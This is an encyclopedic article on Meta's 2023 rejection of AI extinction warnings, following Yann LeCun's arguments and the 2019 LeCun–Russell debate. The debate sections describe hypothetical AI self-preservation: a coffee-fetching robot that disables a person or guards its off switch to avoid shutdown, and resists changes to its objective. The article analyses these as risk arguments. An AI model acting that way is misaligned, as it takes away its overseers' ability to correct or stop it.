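# Meta's rejection of AI extinction warnings in 2023

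## Meta and the AI warnings before June 2023

On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the Extinction Statement). Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was building the same kind of technology, but its leaders did not sign. In the following months they argued publicly that the fear was misplaced, and in July the company released an AI model, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Their dissent mattered outside the company because journalists and governments were trying to find out whether experts agreed. It had begun several years before the Extinction Statement.

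Meta's position drew its scientific authority from Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist. LeCun outlined his career for a US Senate committee in the *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). He joined Bell Labs in 1988 and there developed convolutional networks, now the dominant method for getting computers to interpret images. He became a professor at New York University in 2003, and in 2013 he joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, to found its research laboratory, FAIR. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the loosely brain-inspired programs that underlie modern AI. People in the field often call the three men its godfathers, so nobody could attribute LeCun's disagreement with the other two to ignorance of the subject. He told the senators that his job did not involve developing products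 or policies but did include advising Meta on AI strategy, so he was not a wholly disinterested witness.

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was Meta's president of global affairs and made its case to governments. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, made the decisions. Goldman (2024) notes in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that he is also the controlling shareholder, and that he had to break the deadlock when Meta's executives disagreed about releasing a model.

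### Models, weights and extinction

The argument was about large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. LeCun described the training to the senators as filling in blanks. The system predicts a missing word, and each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside it. This is repeated across a vast quantity of text. The finished model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

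Those internal numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and they hold nearly all the results of training. A developer can keep them on its own servers and let customers send in questions, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can then watch for abuse, close accounts or change the model quickly. Alternatively, it can publish the weights as a file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model, adapt it to a new purpose or train away any safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

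Meta called this "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term, objected in 2024 that Meta was "polluting" it, because the company attached restrictions to its models and did not release its training data. Clegg told Goldman that the complaint reminded him of people who think vinyl is the only true way to hear music. Google and Microsoft had by then switched to the more exact term "open weights".

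Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs or most of humanity's potential. Scenarios for either usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. LeCun thought superintelligence was likely but extinction very unlikely.

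### Zuckerberg in 2017, LeCun in 2019

In July 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for regulation. That month, a viewer asked Zuckerberg about Musk's warning during a live broadcast. According to *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (Lui, 2017), he answered that he was optimistic, that he did not understand the "naysayers", and that their talk was "pretty irresponsible". He added that people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it.

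Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the matter with Zuckerberg, whose understanding of it was "limited". Zuckerberg answered with a post about the good that AI would do in medicine and driving, which also mentioned a prize that a Facebook research paper had just won (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*). Some researchers sided with Zuckerberg. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, complained that many researchers had tried and failed to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

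This was a weak argument. Zuckerberg listed benefits of AI, which nobody had denied, and objected to the tone of the warnings. He gave no reason why the feared events could not happen.

LeCun gave a reason two years later in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American's blog network written with Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The essay argues that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. The two went together in human history because we descend from violent social primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals to gain status and reproduce. But the essay defines intelligence as only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them to a goal, which has to come from elsewhere. Natural selection gave animals their goals, along with an instinct to survive. AI systems never went through natural selection,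 so they need not have that instinct, and will serve "whatever goals we set". LeCun and Zador also suggested that the drive to dominate follows testosterone more closely than intelligence. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females live largely solitary lives and do not seek dominance. Male elephants fight for dominance, while the females cooperate in close groups.

The essay answers the fear of the film villain in its title well enough. It is weaker against a worry that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others had been pressing, which doesn't depend on an AI having any instincts. Being switched off or running short of resources would keep a capable system from reaching almost any goal, so a system that plans well may resist being switched off and gather resources as a means to its goal. LeCun and Zador used the phrase "whatever goals we set" and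 took the setting of goals for granted. On this view the danger lies in that step, because nobody yet knows how to state a goal so exactly that a very capable planner will do only what its makers intended.

They also did not say that AI was safe. They expected armies to turn it into weapons, cited a forecast that it could displace 47 percent of American jobs, and acknowledged that in the worst case superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. But the robots would still be under human command, they wrote, "and we will have only ourselves to blame". They denied that AI would take over without human orders.

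LeCun also argued that the debate was premature. In the online dispute among researchers that autumn, he said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) put the remark at the top of its report. This argument is in tension with the essay, because if nobody can say anything useful about machines that do not exist, nobody can promise that they will be docile.

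Meta had no chatbot to give away in 2017 and 2019, so these early statements were not made up to promote Llama. Critics could later suspect that Meta played down the dangers of AI because it wanted to give its models away. The early statements may still have been self-interested, because Meta had a large commercial interest in AI's reputation, even though most of its AI worked out of sight, ranking posts and moderating content. LeCun's attachment to openness also went back to his hiring. He told Goldman that his first question to Zuckerberg about the job had been whether Facebook would publish its work.

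### The first LLaMA

In November 2022 FAIR released Galactica, Meta's first prominent attempt at a public language model. It was trained on scientific texts, and its weights were openly available. Galactica invented research papers and wrote seriously about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's researchers took it down after three days of harsh criticism from scientists. Less than two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but became a sensation. LeCun was unimpressed, as Carpenter (2023) reported that January in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*

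Meta announced its next model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes four versions, with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the two largest on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. The smaller versions were meant for researchers who wanted to run and study the model without a large company's computers. Meta said that it wanted outsiders to work on the known faults of such models, including bias, toxic output and made-up information. To "prevent misuse", it said, it released the model under a non-commercial licence and decided case by case whether to give access to the weights to applicants from academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories.

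Most of what is known about how Meta arrived at this is second-hand. According to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*, from early 2024, the company felt left behind by the excitement over ChatGPT, and LeCun proposed making its own language model, then called Genesis, open source. Meta's lawyers warned that this could draw the attention of regulators, who might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries getting hold of the model. Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. GZERO Media presents the episode as already reported and names no participant as its source. It also says Meta published LLaMA "for all to use", which is wrong for February 2023, when outsiders had to apply for access. Goldman, who interviewed LeCun and Clegg, places a very similar dispute in the summer, over Llama 2, and attributes the caution about the first model to Galactica. LeCun had said much the same at the time, writing on Twitter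 that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". The same argument may have happened twice, or GZERO Media may have conflated events from the two releases. Both accounts say that LeCun argued for open release and Zuckerberg made the final decision.

The restrictions lasted about a week. In early March, a user on the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download LLaMA's weights. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, claiming copyright infringement, and a spokesperson defended the release policy as a balance of "responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) noted on 8 March that Meta had no intention of giving up open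 research. Clegg later said the effort to restrict access to LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

People drew opposite lessons from the leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told the public to prepare for personalised spam and phishing. In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had in effect put a powerful tool "in the hands of bad actors" with little forethought. These warnings were mainly about what might follow, and they rested on the sound observation that a promise of controlled access is worth little once a single approved user breaks it. People inside Meta saw the leak more as evidence of demand. LeCun recalled messages saying that the model was valuable enough to found an industry on and that the company had to open it up. Law firms and hospitals could adapt such a model without sharing their data. By the summer that demand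 had become an argument for releasing Llama 2.

### The spring of 2023

While LLaMA was spreading, the warnings were moving from specialist circles to the front pages. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked developers to use the pause to work with policymakers on oversight systems. Musk, Wozniak, Bengio and Russell were among those who signed. Kahn (2023) covered the letter on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

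A rumour spread that LeCun had signed the letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI. He tweeted, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* quoted the tweet, which he later deleted. In May, Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* still listed him as a signer, in the same passage that quoted his disagreement with Hinton. This small error presented a public opponent of the letter as a supporter at a time when many readers were treating lists of names as a guide to expert consensus, even though such lists leave out anyone who declined to sign.

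In April LeCun set out his objections in an online discussion with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". VentureBeat reported that it drew thousands of viewers. LeCun said that a call to delay research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism", and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press. He proposed regulating products but not research, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, by testing them on a small scale and stopping if real harm appeared. The weakness of this proposal is that small-scale trials work only for dangers that appear early and can be contained. A model can't be recalled once its weights are public, as Meta had learned the month before. LeCun shared some of the signers' worries, such as the difficulty of making AI systems controllable and factual. He also said there was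 "no question" that machines would match or surpass people in every domain, probably within a few decades. He disagreed with the letter about how soon this would happen and whether engineers could manage it when it did.

Hinton announced on 1 May that he was leaving his part-time job at Google so he could speak freely. He had once thought machines might need 50 years to outsmart people, but now tentatively estimated 5 to 20. Asked in March whether AI could wipe out humanity, he had said that it was "not inconceivable". He had not signed the pause letter because he did not believe the United States should stop while China carried on. LeCun, who also opposed the pause, told MIT Technology Review that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate people merely because they were smarter, and that he expected "a new renaissance for humanity". Of the three winners of the 2018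 Turing Award, only Bengio supported the pause, though Hinton shared his fear of AI.

Three days after Hinton's announcement, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of what the White House (2023) called "four American companies at the forefront of AI innovation": Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden also dropped in. The White House did not invite Zuckerberg, who had said "A.I." more than 20 times in his opening remarks to investors the week before. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an official told CNN the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", above all in consumer products. This was a defensible judgment of Meta's place in the market, since the company was promising its first commercial generative AI for December. Nothing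 in the explanation suggests that the administration was punishing Meta for its views or for the leak. But the large company most sceptical of AI's gravest dangers was absent when the government met the industry to discuss the dangers of AI. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Altman and Amodei signed the Extinction Statement before the end of the month.

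## May 2023: the extinction statement Meta's leaders did not sign

The Extinction Statement appeared on the website of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement is 22 words long. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble is more than twice as long.

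The sentence leaves out most of what researchers argue about, including how likely extinction is, when it might happen, how AI might cause it, and how to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that such a short text could unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific dangers or what to do. He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

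Altman had criticised the pause letter, published two months earlier, for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, said the extinction statement hardly had more nuance but had at least dropped the pause. He thought its vagueness appealed to Altman and Amodei because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Meyer had no evidence of their motives, and Altman had asked the Senate for regulation in May, although signing the statement did not commit anyone to anything.

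The sentence commits signers to so little that a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thought extinction was. Someone who put the chance at 50 percent could sign, and so could someone who put it at 1 percent, since a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is arguably reason enough for a global effort. The environmentalist Bill McKibben's reason for signing had little to do with how AI works. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

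It is not clear that all of Meta's leaders read the Extinction Statement and turned it down. Any who did probably disagreed with the fear of extinction itself, or at least with giving it such prominence. They could not have objected to the remedy, as Hinton did when he declined to sign the pause letter despite sharing the fear behind it, because the statement did not propose one.

### Gathering the names

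The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several large AI laboratories, where some employees signed. In ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Hendrycks said the Center for AI Safety released it because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". According to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified each signatory by email or personal contact. By the following day, the website also had a form for others to apply to sign.

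More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was released. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Hinton, Bengio and several AI professors at Chinese universities also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook.

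The 350 signatories included people who were not AI experts, although Roose described them as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. In the Center for AI Safety's online list as of 31 May, roughly half the names are labelled "AI Scientists". The rest are "Other Notable Figures", among them physicists, philosophers, law professors, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. The labels are loose, since Altman is listed in the second group.

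### How Meta's absence became news

In its list of notable signatories, the press release named the companies whose executives had signed, then added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". The names displayed on 31 May also included nobody from Amazon, Apple or Nvidia, but the organisers did not mention that. They advertised the signature of Andrew Barto, "an author" of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, without adding that his co-author, Richard Sutton, was missing from the list. Meta's absence became news partly because the organisers pointed it out. Their decision to do so was defensible, since Meta had one of the world's best-known AI laboratories and its chief scientist was already arguing in public against the warnings.

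Some reporters changed the claim when they repeated it. Roose mentioned only LeCun, who "had not signed as of Tuesday", and IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* repeated his point. Meyer wrote that the press release "notes pointedly" that "no one from Meta" had signed, although it referred only to leaders. The trade publication The Decoder copied the organisers' list but shortened the line to "Meta has not signed". The telecoms publication Mobile World Live called Meta a "notable absentee" from a group of companies that had co-signed.

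The signatories were individuals, so no company had co-signed the statement. A later version of the Center for AI Safety's list includes two Meta employees: Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, and Angie French, a director of marketing science. Neither name was displayed on 31 May, so Meyer's wording may have been accurate when he wrote it. Two signatories in a company of tens of thousands are not evidence of a revolt against LeCun, but they do suggest that Meta had no effective ban on signing.

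Mobile World Live also said that Meta's absence backed a recent message from the company that fears about AI might be overblown. The message was a Twitter post in which LeCun wrote that AI researchers' "most common reaction" to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". Silicon UK's *AI Leaders Warn of Extinction Risk to Humans* used the same post to show that some leading figures disagreed with the warnings. But the post, which Silicon UK reproduced, is dated 4 May, almost four weeks before the Extinction Statement came out. In it, LeCun endorsed another user's comment as "absolutely correct".

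The post is good evidence of what LeCun thought about such warnings in general, but it cannot be his reply to this one. He also wrote it on his own Twitter account, so it is not an explanation from Meta. The reports in the New York Times, Fortune and the trade press contain no statement from Meta about why its leaders had not signed. LeCun made his case at length in June.

### Possible reasons for not signing

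LeCun had already rejected the premise of the pause letter, so disagreement is by far the most likely reason he did not sign. He seems to have thought his fellow prizewinners agreed with him more than they did. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* reproduces a Facebook exchange from that spring in which LeCun told Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, that neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and written of possible catastrophe, and reminded him of Hinton's "not inconceivable".

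Bengio, Hinton and Aaronson all later signed the Extinction Statement. This did not prove LeCun wrong, because the statement gives no probability and he had not said what he would count as significant. But people who want a risk to rank with nuclear war can hardly think it negligible. According to the preamble, the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. That meant letting both those experts and everyone else know that the concern was shared. LeCun's remark suggests there was some need for this, even among people who had known each other for decades.

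There is less evidence of what Zuckerberg and Clegg thought. Zuckerberg had dismissed Musk's warnings in 2017, but that was long before ChatGPT, and many people had changed their minds since.

Someone could also think that AI carries some risk of extinction and still dislike the statement's comparison with nuclear weapons, which exist and have killed people, whereas superintelligence was hypothetical. Others thought the warning drew attention away from harm already under way. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, tweeted that people should worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer system in the Terminator films. Meyer was also less worried about extinction than about AI slowly damaging society, as he thought social media had. Neither was defending Meta, and Meyer's complaint about social media applied to its main business.

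Meta also had commercial reasons to be wary of signing. An executive who had ranked AI with nuclear war would have struggled to defend another release like LLaMA. Signing might also have looked like support for the rules that some signatories wanted. The week before, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman had also backed government licences for the makers of the largest models. IT Brew reported the objection that such licensing could give a few companies a de facto monopoly. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to shut out competitors.

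These incentives were real, but there is no direct evidence that they were why Meta's leaders did not sign the statement in May. Companies that kept their model weights private also stood to gain from strict licensing, so explaining Meta's absence by its business plans gives equal reason to suspect its rivals' signatures. That suspicion fits the executives who signed better than the university professors, most of whom had no AI company to protect.

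It is also possible that nobody asked Meta's leaders. Roose reported that the statement reached "several" laboratories through personal contacts, but it is unclear from the reports whether Meta was one of them. This could explain why the leaders' names were missing on the morning of 30 May, but it is a much weaker explanation for their absence after newspapers around the world had covered the story and while the website was accepting new names. Bill Gates was not among the names displayed on 31 May but appears near the top of the later list. LeCun, Zuckerberg and Clegg are not on that list.

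A missing name did not by itself show that someone was sceptical. Musk and Wozniak were not on the list at release, although both had signed the pause letter. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus, who had just argued before the Senate for more regulation of AI, was missing too. LeCun's scepticism was already clear from what he had written.

### A list without a denominator

The signatures on the Extinction Statement are not enough to work out what share of experts agreed with it. That would take the total number of experts and the number who agreed, and the signatures give at most part of the second number. The list also can't distinguish between people who disagreed, people who agreed but never sign petitions, and people who had not heard of the statement, because none of them appear on it.

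Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people were qualified to judge the question and 200 of them signed. If the other 4,800 all disagreed with the statement, 4 percent of the experts supported it. If they had not seen it, support could have been as high as 100 percent. Another 100 signatures would raise the lower figure to 6 percent and leave the upper one unchanged. The list was therefore compatible with an expert consensus that extinction risk should be a global priority and with a consensus against it.

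The absence of Meta's leaders is also a poor measure of what AI researchers thought, because those leaders were a handful of colleagues with the same commercial interests. If all of them had refused to sign on principle, that would have shown that the heads of the large AI companies were divided, but almost nothing about the views of the thousands of researchers who worked elsewhere, or even of those at Meta.

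Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award had signed, and LeCun had not. Journalists could cite that fraction, but it covered only three people, and their prize had nothing to do with their views on risk. The press release instead counted "three Turing Award winners" among its signatories. The third was Martin Hellman, who had won for his work in cryptography. Dozens of other living winners had not signed. The press release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. That figure was a share of a defined population, but it measured public opinion.

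Hendrycks told Roose that it was a common misconception, even within the AI field, that there were only "a handful of doomers". He also said that many people in the field would express concern in private, and that the Extinction Statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The list of signatories supports his first claim, since it had hundreds of verified names, including some of the most senior people in the industry.

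The list could not show how many others agreed in private. Hendrycks was relying on the people he had talked to, and researchers who worry about AI are more likely to confide in the head of an AI safety organisation than those who do not. LeCun's post about face palming had the same problem. He gave no figures for his claim about what most AI researchers thought, and colleagues who found the warnings silly were probably more willing to tell him so. Testing either man's claim required putting the same question to a large group of researchers chosen in advance, as several surveys did.

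## June 2023: LeCun's case that extinction fears are preposterous

On 13 June 2023, two weeks after the Extinction Statement came out, Meta brought reporters to Paris to see its latest AI research. LeCun presented his work and told them why he thought the warnings were wrong. BBC News quoted him calling one of the fears "preposterously ridiculous".

ABC News later credited the phrase to MIT Technology Review, in an article excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Both credits are sound, because Heikkilä (2023), who was at Meta's Paris headquarters for the magazine that week, also quoted the same two words in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, covered the event for Fortune and heard "just preposterous". LeCun was probably making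 the same point to a group of reporters, and the phrase does not seem to have been exclusive to either outlet.

The reports differ more on what he was ridiculing. In the BBC's fullest quotation, he ridiculed the idea that scientists would turn on a superintelligent system and it would take over the world "within minutes". Kahn described a similar scenario, in which people stumble into building superintelligence and lose control of it before they notice. But the BBC's opening lines applied the phrase to fears of AI "posing a threat to humanity", and MIT Technology Review's main feature, which Low (2023) reposted, applied it to "doomerism" in general. These claims are different because someone can dismiss a takeover within minutes and still fear that people will lose control of AI over several years.

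LeCun also rejected the broader fear. In October, before a British government conference on AI safety, he told the Financial Times that it was "preposterous" to think AI might kill humanity, whether by design or by default. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported this as a remark about today's AI. The Financial Times article doesn't limit it that way, so The Decoder's version sounds much more cautious than the original.

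LeCun conceded to the BBC, as he had in April, that AI would surpass human intelligence, though researchers still lacked essential concepts and would need years, if not decades, to find them. In the October interview he said machines would one day be more intelligent than people in most domains. He found this exciting because he expected the machines to do what people told them. His case therefore depended on showing that people would keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

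### What language models lacked

LeCun told the Financial Times that large language models, the technology that had caused the alarm, did not understand how the world works and were "not capable of real reasoning" or of planning. He said a 17-year-old could learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but no self-driving car could train itself that quickly. He also said, according to Citi Newsroom, that AI could pass the American bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes. He thought the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until researchers had a design that could rival even a cat at learning.

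He traced these failings to the way language models write, one word after another, which never requires them to compare possible actions and predict where each would lead. In Paris he said that such models made things up, could not be steered reliably, and might never have guardrails that were hard for users to get round. He told the reporters that people who called them unsafe were right, "but it's also not the future". He predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon them for something better.

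LeCun agreed with the people he was mocking that nobody should hand great power to a language model, so his position was closer to theirs than the headlines suggested. He thought they were wrong to picture superintelligence as a bigger ChatGPT with the same faults.

But the limits of current models bear mainly on when the danger might arrive. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the danger is serious, wrote in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. Byrnes understood LeCun to think that human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away, though it would not come from language models.

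LeCun answered that nobody can make a machine safe before somebody has designed it. He told the BBC that asking about the safety of advanced AI in 2023 was like asking someone in 1930, when there were no turbojets, to make a turbojet safe. This is a fair objection to detailed safety rules, but it conflicts with his optimism as much as his 2019 remark about the sex of angels did. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that "we haven't even begun to solve" the engineering problem, then a few sentences later that he had thought about it for years and believed there was a way to solve it.

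### Einstein and the coffee robot

LeCun also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He told the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to rule others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He told TIME that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent, and he repeated the orangutan example from his 2019 essay with Zador.

The example shows that great intelligence can exist without much appetite for power, but it is less useful for predicting what happens between groups of very different ability. Einstein was slightly cleverer than his colleagues and depended on other people for food, money and a laboratory. The gap between humans and orangutans is much larger, and orangutans can live only where humans leave them forest.

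Stuart Russell had already given LeCun a more exact reply. When LeCun posted the 2019 essay on Facebook, Russell, Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. Russell's worry, known as instrumental convergence, was that a capable system may resist shutdown as a means to almost any goal. He illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. He modeled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and tries to collect the most reward.

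Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and that a person might switch it off on the way, with probability *p*. If the robot leaves that person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can first press a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above zero, even though the robot has no hatred, survival instinct or interest in power.

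LeCun said he understood this perfectly well but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" whose engineers were brilliant enough to build such a machine and stupid enough to give it that objective. Real engineers, he argued, would add a safeguard. He wrote that Russell's warning was like saying that cars without brakes will kill people. "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" A safeguard does work in the toy problem. If the robot receives a penalty *c* for disabling a person, pressing the button earns it 1 − *c*, and it will leave the person alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*.

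Penalizing one bad action does not remove the robot's underlying reason for taking it. The robot can still gain *p* by avoiding shutdown some other way. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he argued that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, since a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field round its off switch instead. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to prevent. Another participant, Richard Mallah, thought there were too many such caveats for anyone to write them all into an objective.

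LeCun also answered that once the coffee had arrived, the robot would have no more reason to preserve itself. That is true of errands, but people most want to stop a faulty robot before it finishes, and some goals have no end point. Elliot Olds, who began that part of the thread, gave the example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun also said that engineers could add new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour. But a system that plans only to achieve its present objective has the same reason to stop engineers from changing that objective as to prevent a shutdown, since either would leave the objective unmet.

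If all that failed, he wrote, people could physically attack any machine or build a second AI solely to neutralise the first. He compared these defensive systems to police with jurisdiction only over other AIs. He was confident that the specialised machine would always win, given similar computing power. But its designers would also have to get its objective right, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

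The best evidence in the exchange came from LeCun's own employer. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell used this to argue that Facebook was not very intelligent but was very powerful, and that its engineers had given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable because side effects had appeared and people had corrected them.

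Both men had a point. Facebook's engineers did choose badly, and they could correct the mistake because their ranking software could not stop them. Bengio worried that such mistakes would become harder to correct. He wrote that faulty objectives did only local damage when the agents were weak, but that more capable agents would exploit the faults better, do more harm and leave less time to react.

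By the end LeCun had conceded that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that designers must be able to update it. He still thought it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Russell's proof shows that avoiding shutdown is the best policy in one simple set-up, but not how often a real system would learn such a policy, so it does not settle how likely that accident is. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air" throughout the thread, although LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points.

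### Not building it

In Paris, LeCun relied more on common sense. He told the BBC that progress would be gradual, and that researchers might first get an AI as capable as a rat, which would still run in a data centre with an off switch. He said, "And if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it." Kahn heard him say that people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems that they had not thoroughly tested in closed virtual environments.

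This works if a single careful builder makes the decision. In 2023 several companies were racing one another, and each had to consider what the others would do. Suppose two firms both think a new system is somewhat risky and would rather neither released it. Each may still release it, because holding back alone gives up the market without removing the danger. They need an agreement that both can check, and good sense inside each firm can't replace one. In 2019 Mallah had raised the commercial pressure to sell AI before it was safe enough, and Bengio had asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system, more likely out of greed than stupidity.

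Meta was under such pressure itself, as investors and the press complained that it lagged in generative AI. The week before the Paris event, Kahn reported, Zuckerberg told employees that Meta would put the technology "into every single one of our products". LeCun said nobody could reliably control this technology's behaviour. The stakes were low, since the first products were to be stickers and chatbots with personalities, and a company may reasonably accept small faults in a sticker generator. Still, it is hard to see from this how a company would recognise when it should stop.

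The off switch was an awkward argument for Meta in particular, which had no switch for the leaked copies of LLaMA.

LeCun answered that well-meaning people would outnumber and outbuild the others. He told TIME that the printing press and the internet had also helped people spread falsehoods, and that the benefits had been worth it. He granted that this reasoning fails if the risk is existential. For people who believe it is, he said, "the trade-off is not a trade-off", but he thought they had no good grounds for that belief. Byrnes objected that good people can defend themselves with powerful AI only if somebody knows how to make it do what they want.

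Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, criticized how people who feared extinction weighed risks. She told Heikkilä that you normally multiply the probability of an outcome by its cost, but that these people had "essentially put an infinite cost" on extinction, so no other problem could compete for attention.

The argument for concern doesn't depend on counting all the generations who would never be born, though some people do reason like that. One reader of Byrnes's post counted only the 8 billion people now alive. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a finite number that most people would take seriously. Pineau's own method therefore requires an estimate of the probability, and calling the discussion "unhinged", as she did, doesn't provide one.

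### Learning from accidents

LeCun also used the turbojet to argue that AI could be made safe. Jet engines sound terrifying and can fail in countless ways, yet careful engineering has made them among the most reliable machines in use. He thought Hinton and Bengio had concluded that nobody could make AI safe because they could not imagine how to do it themselves. He told TIME that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand passengers without testing it.

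TIME's editors added a note to that passage, saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind modern aviation safety. Engineers could learn from each crash because plenty of people remained to investigate it and build the next aircraft, which would not be true after an accident that killed everyone.

LeCun's gradualism is a partial answer. If AI improves in small steps, the faults of a rat-level system may show up long before a human-level system exists, and the early accidents will be survivable. AI would then be much more like aviation. But this argument assumes that the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, and Russell's robot is a case where they might not. A robot too simple to understand its off switch will never interfere with it, so years of safe operation would be weak evidence that a successor that understood the switch would also be safe.

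### Objectives and guardrails

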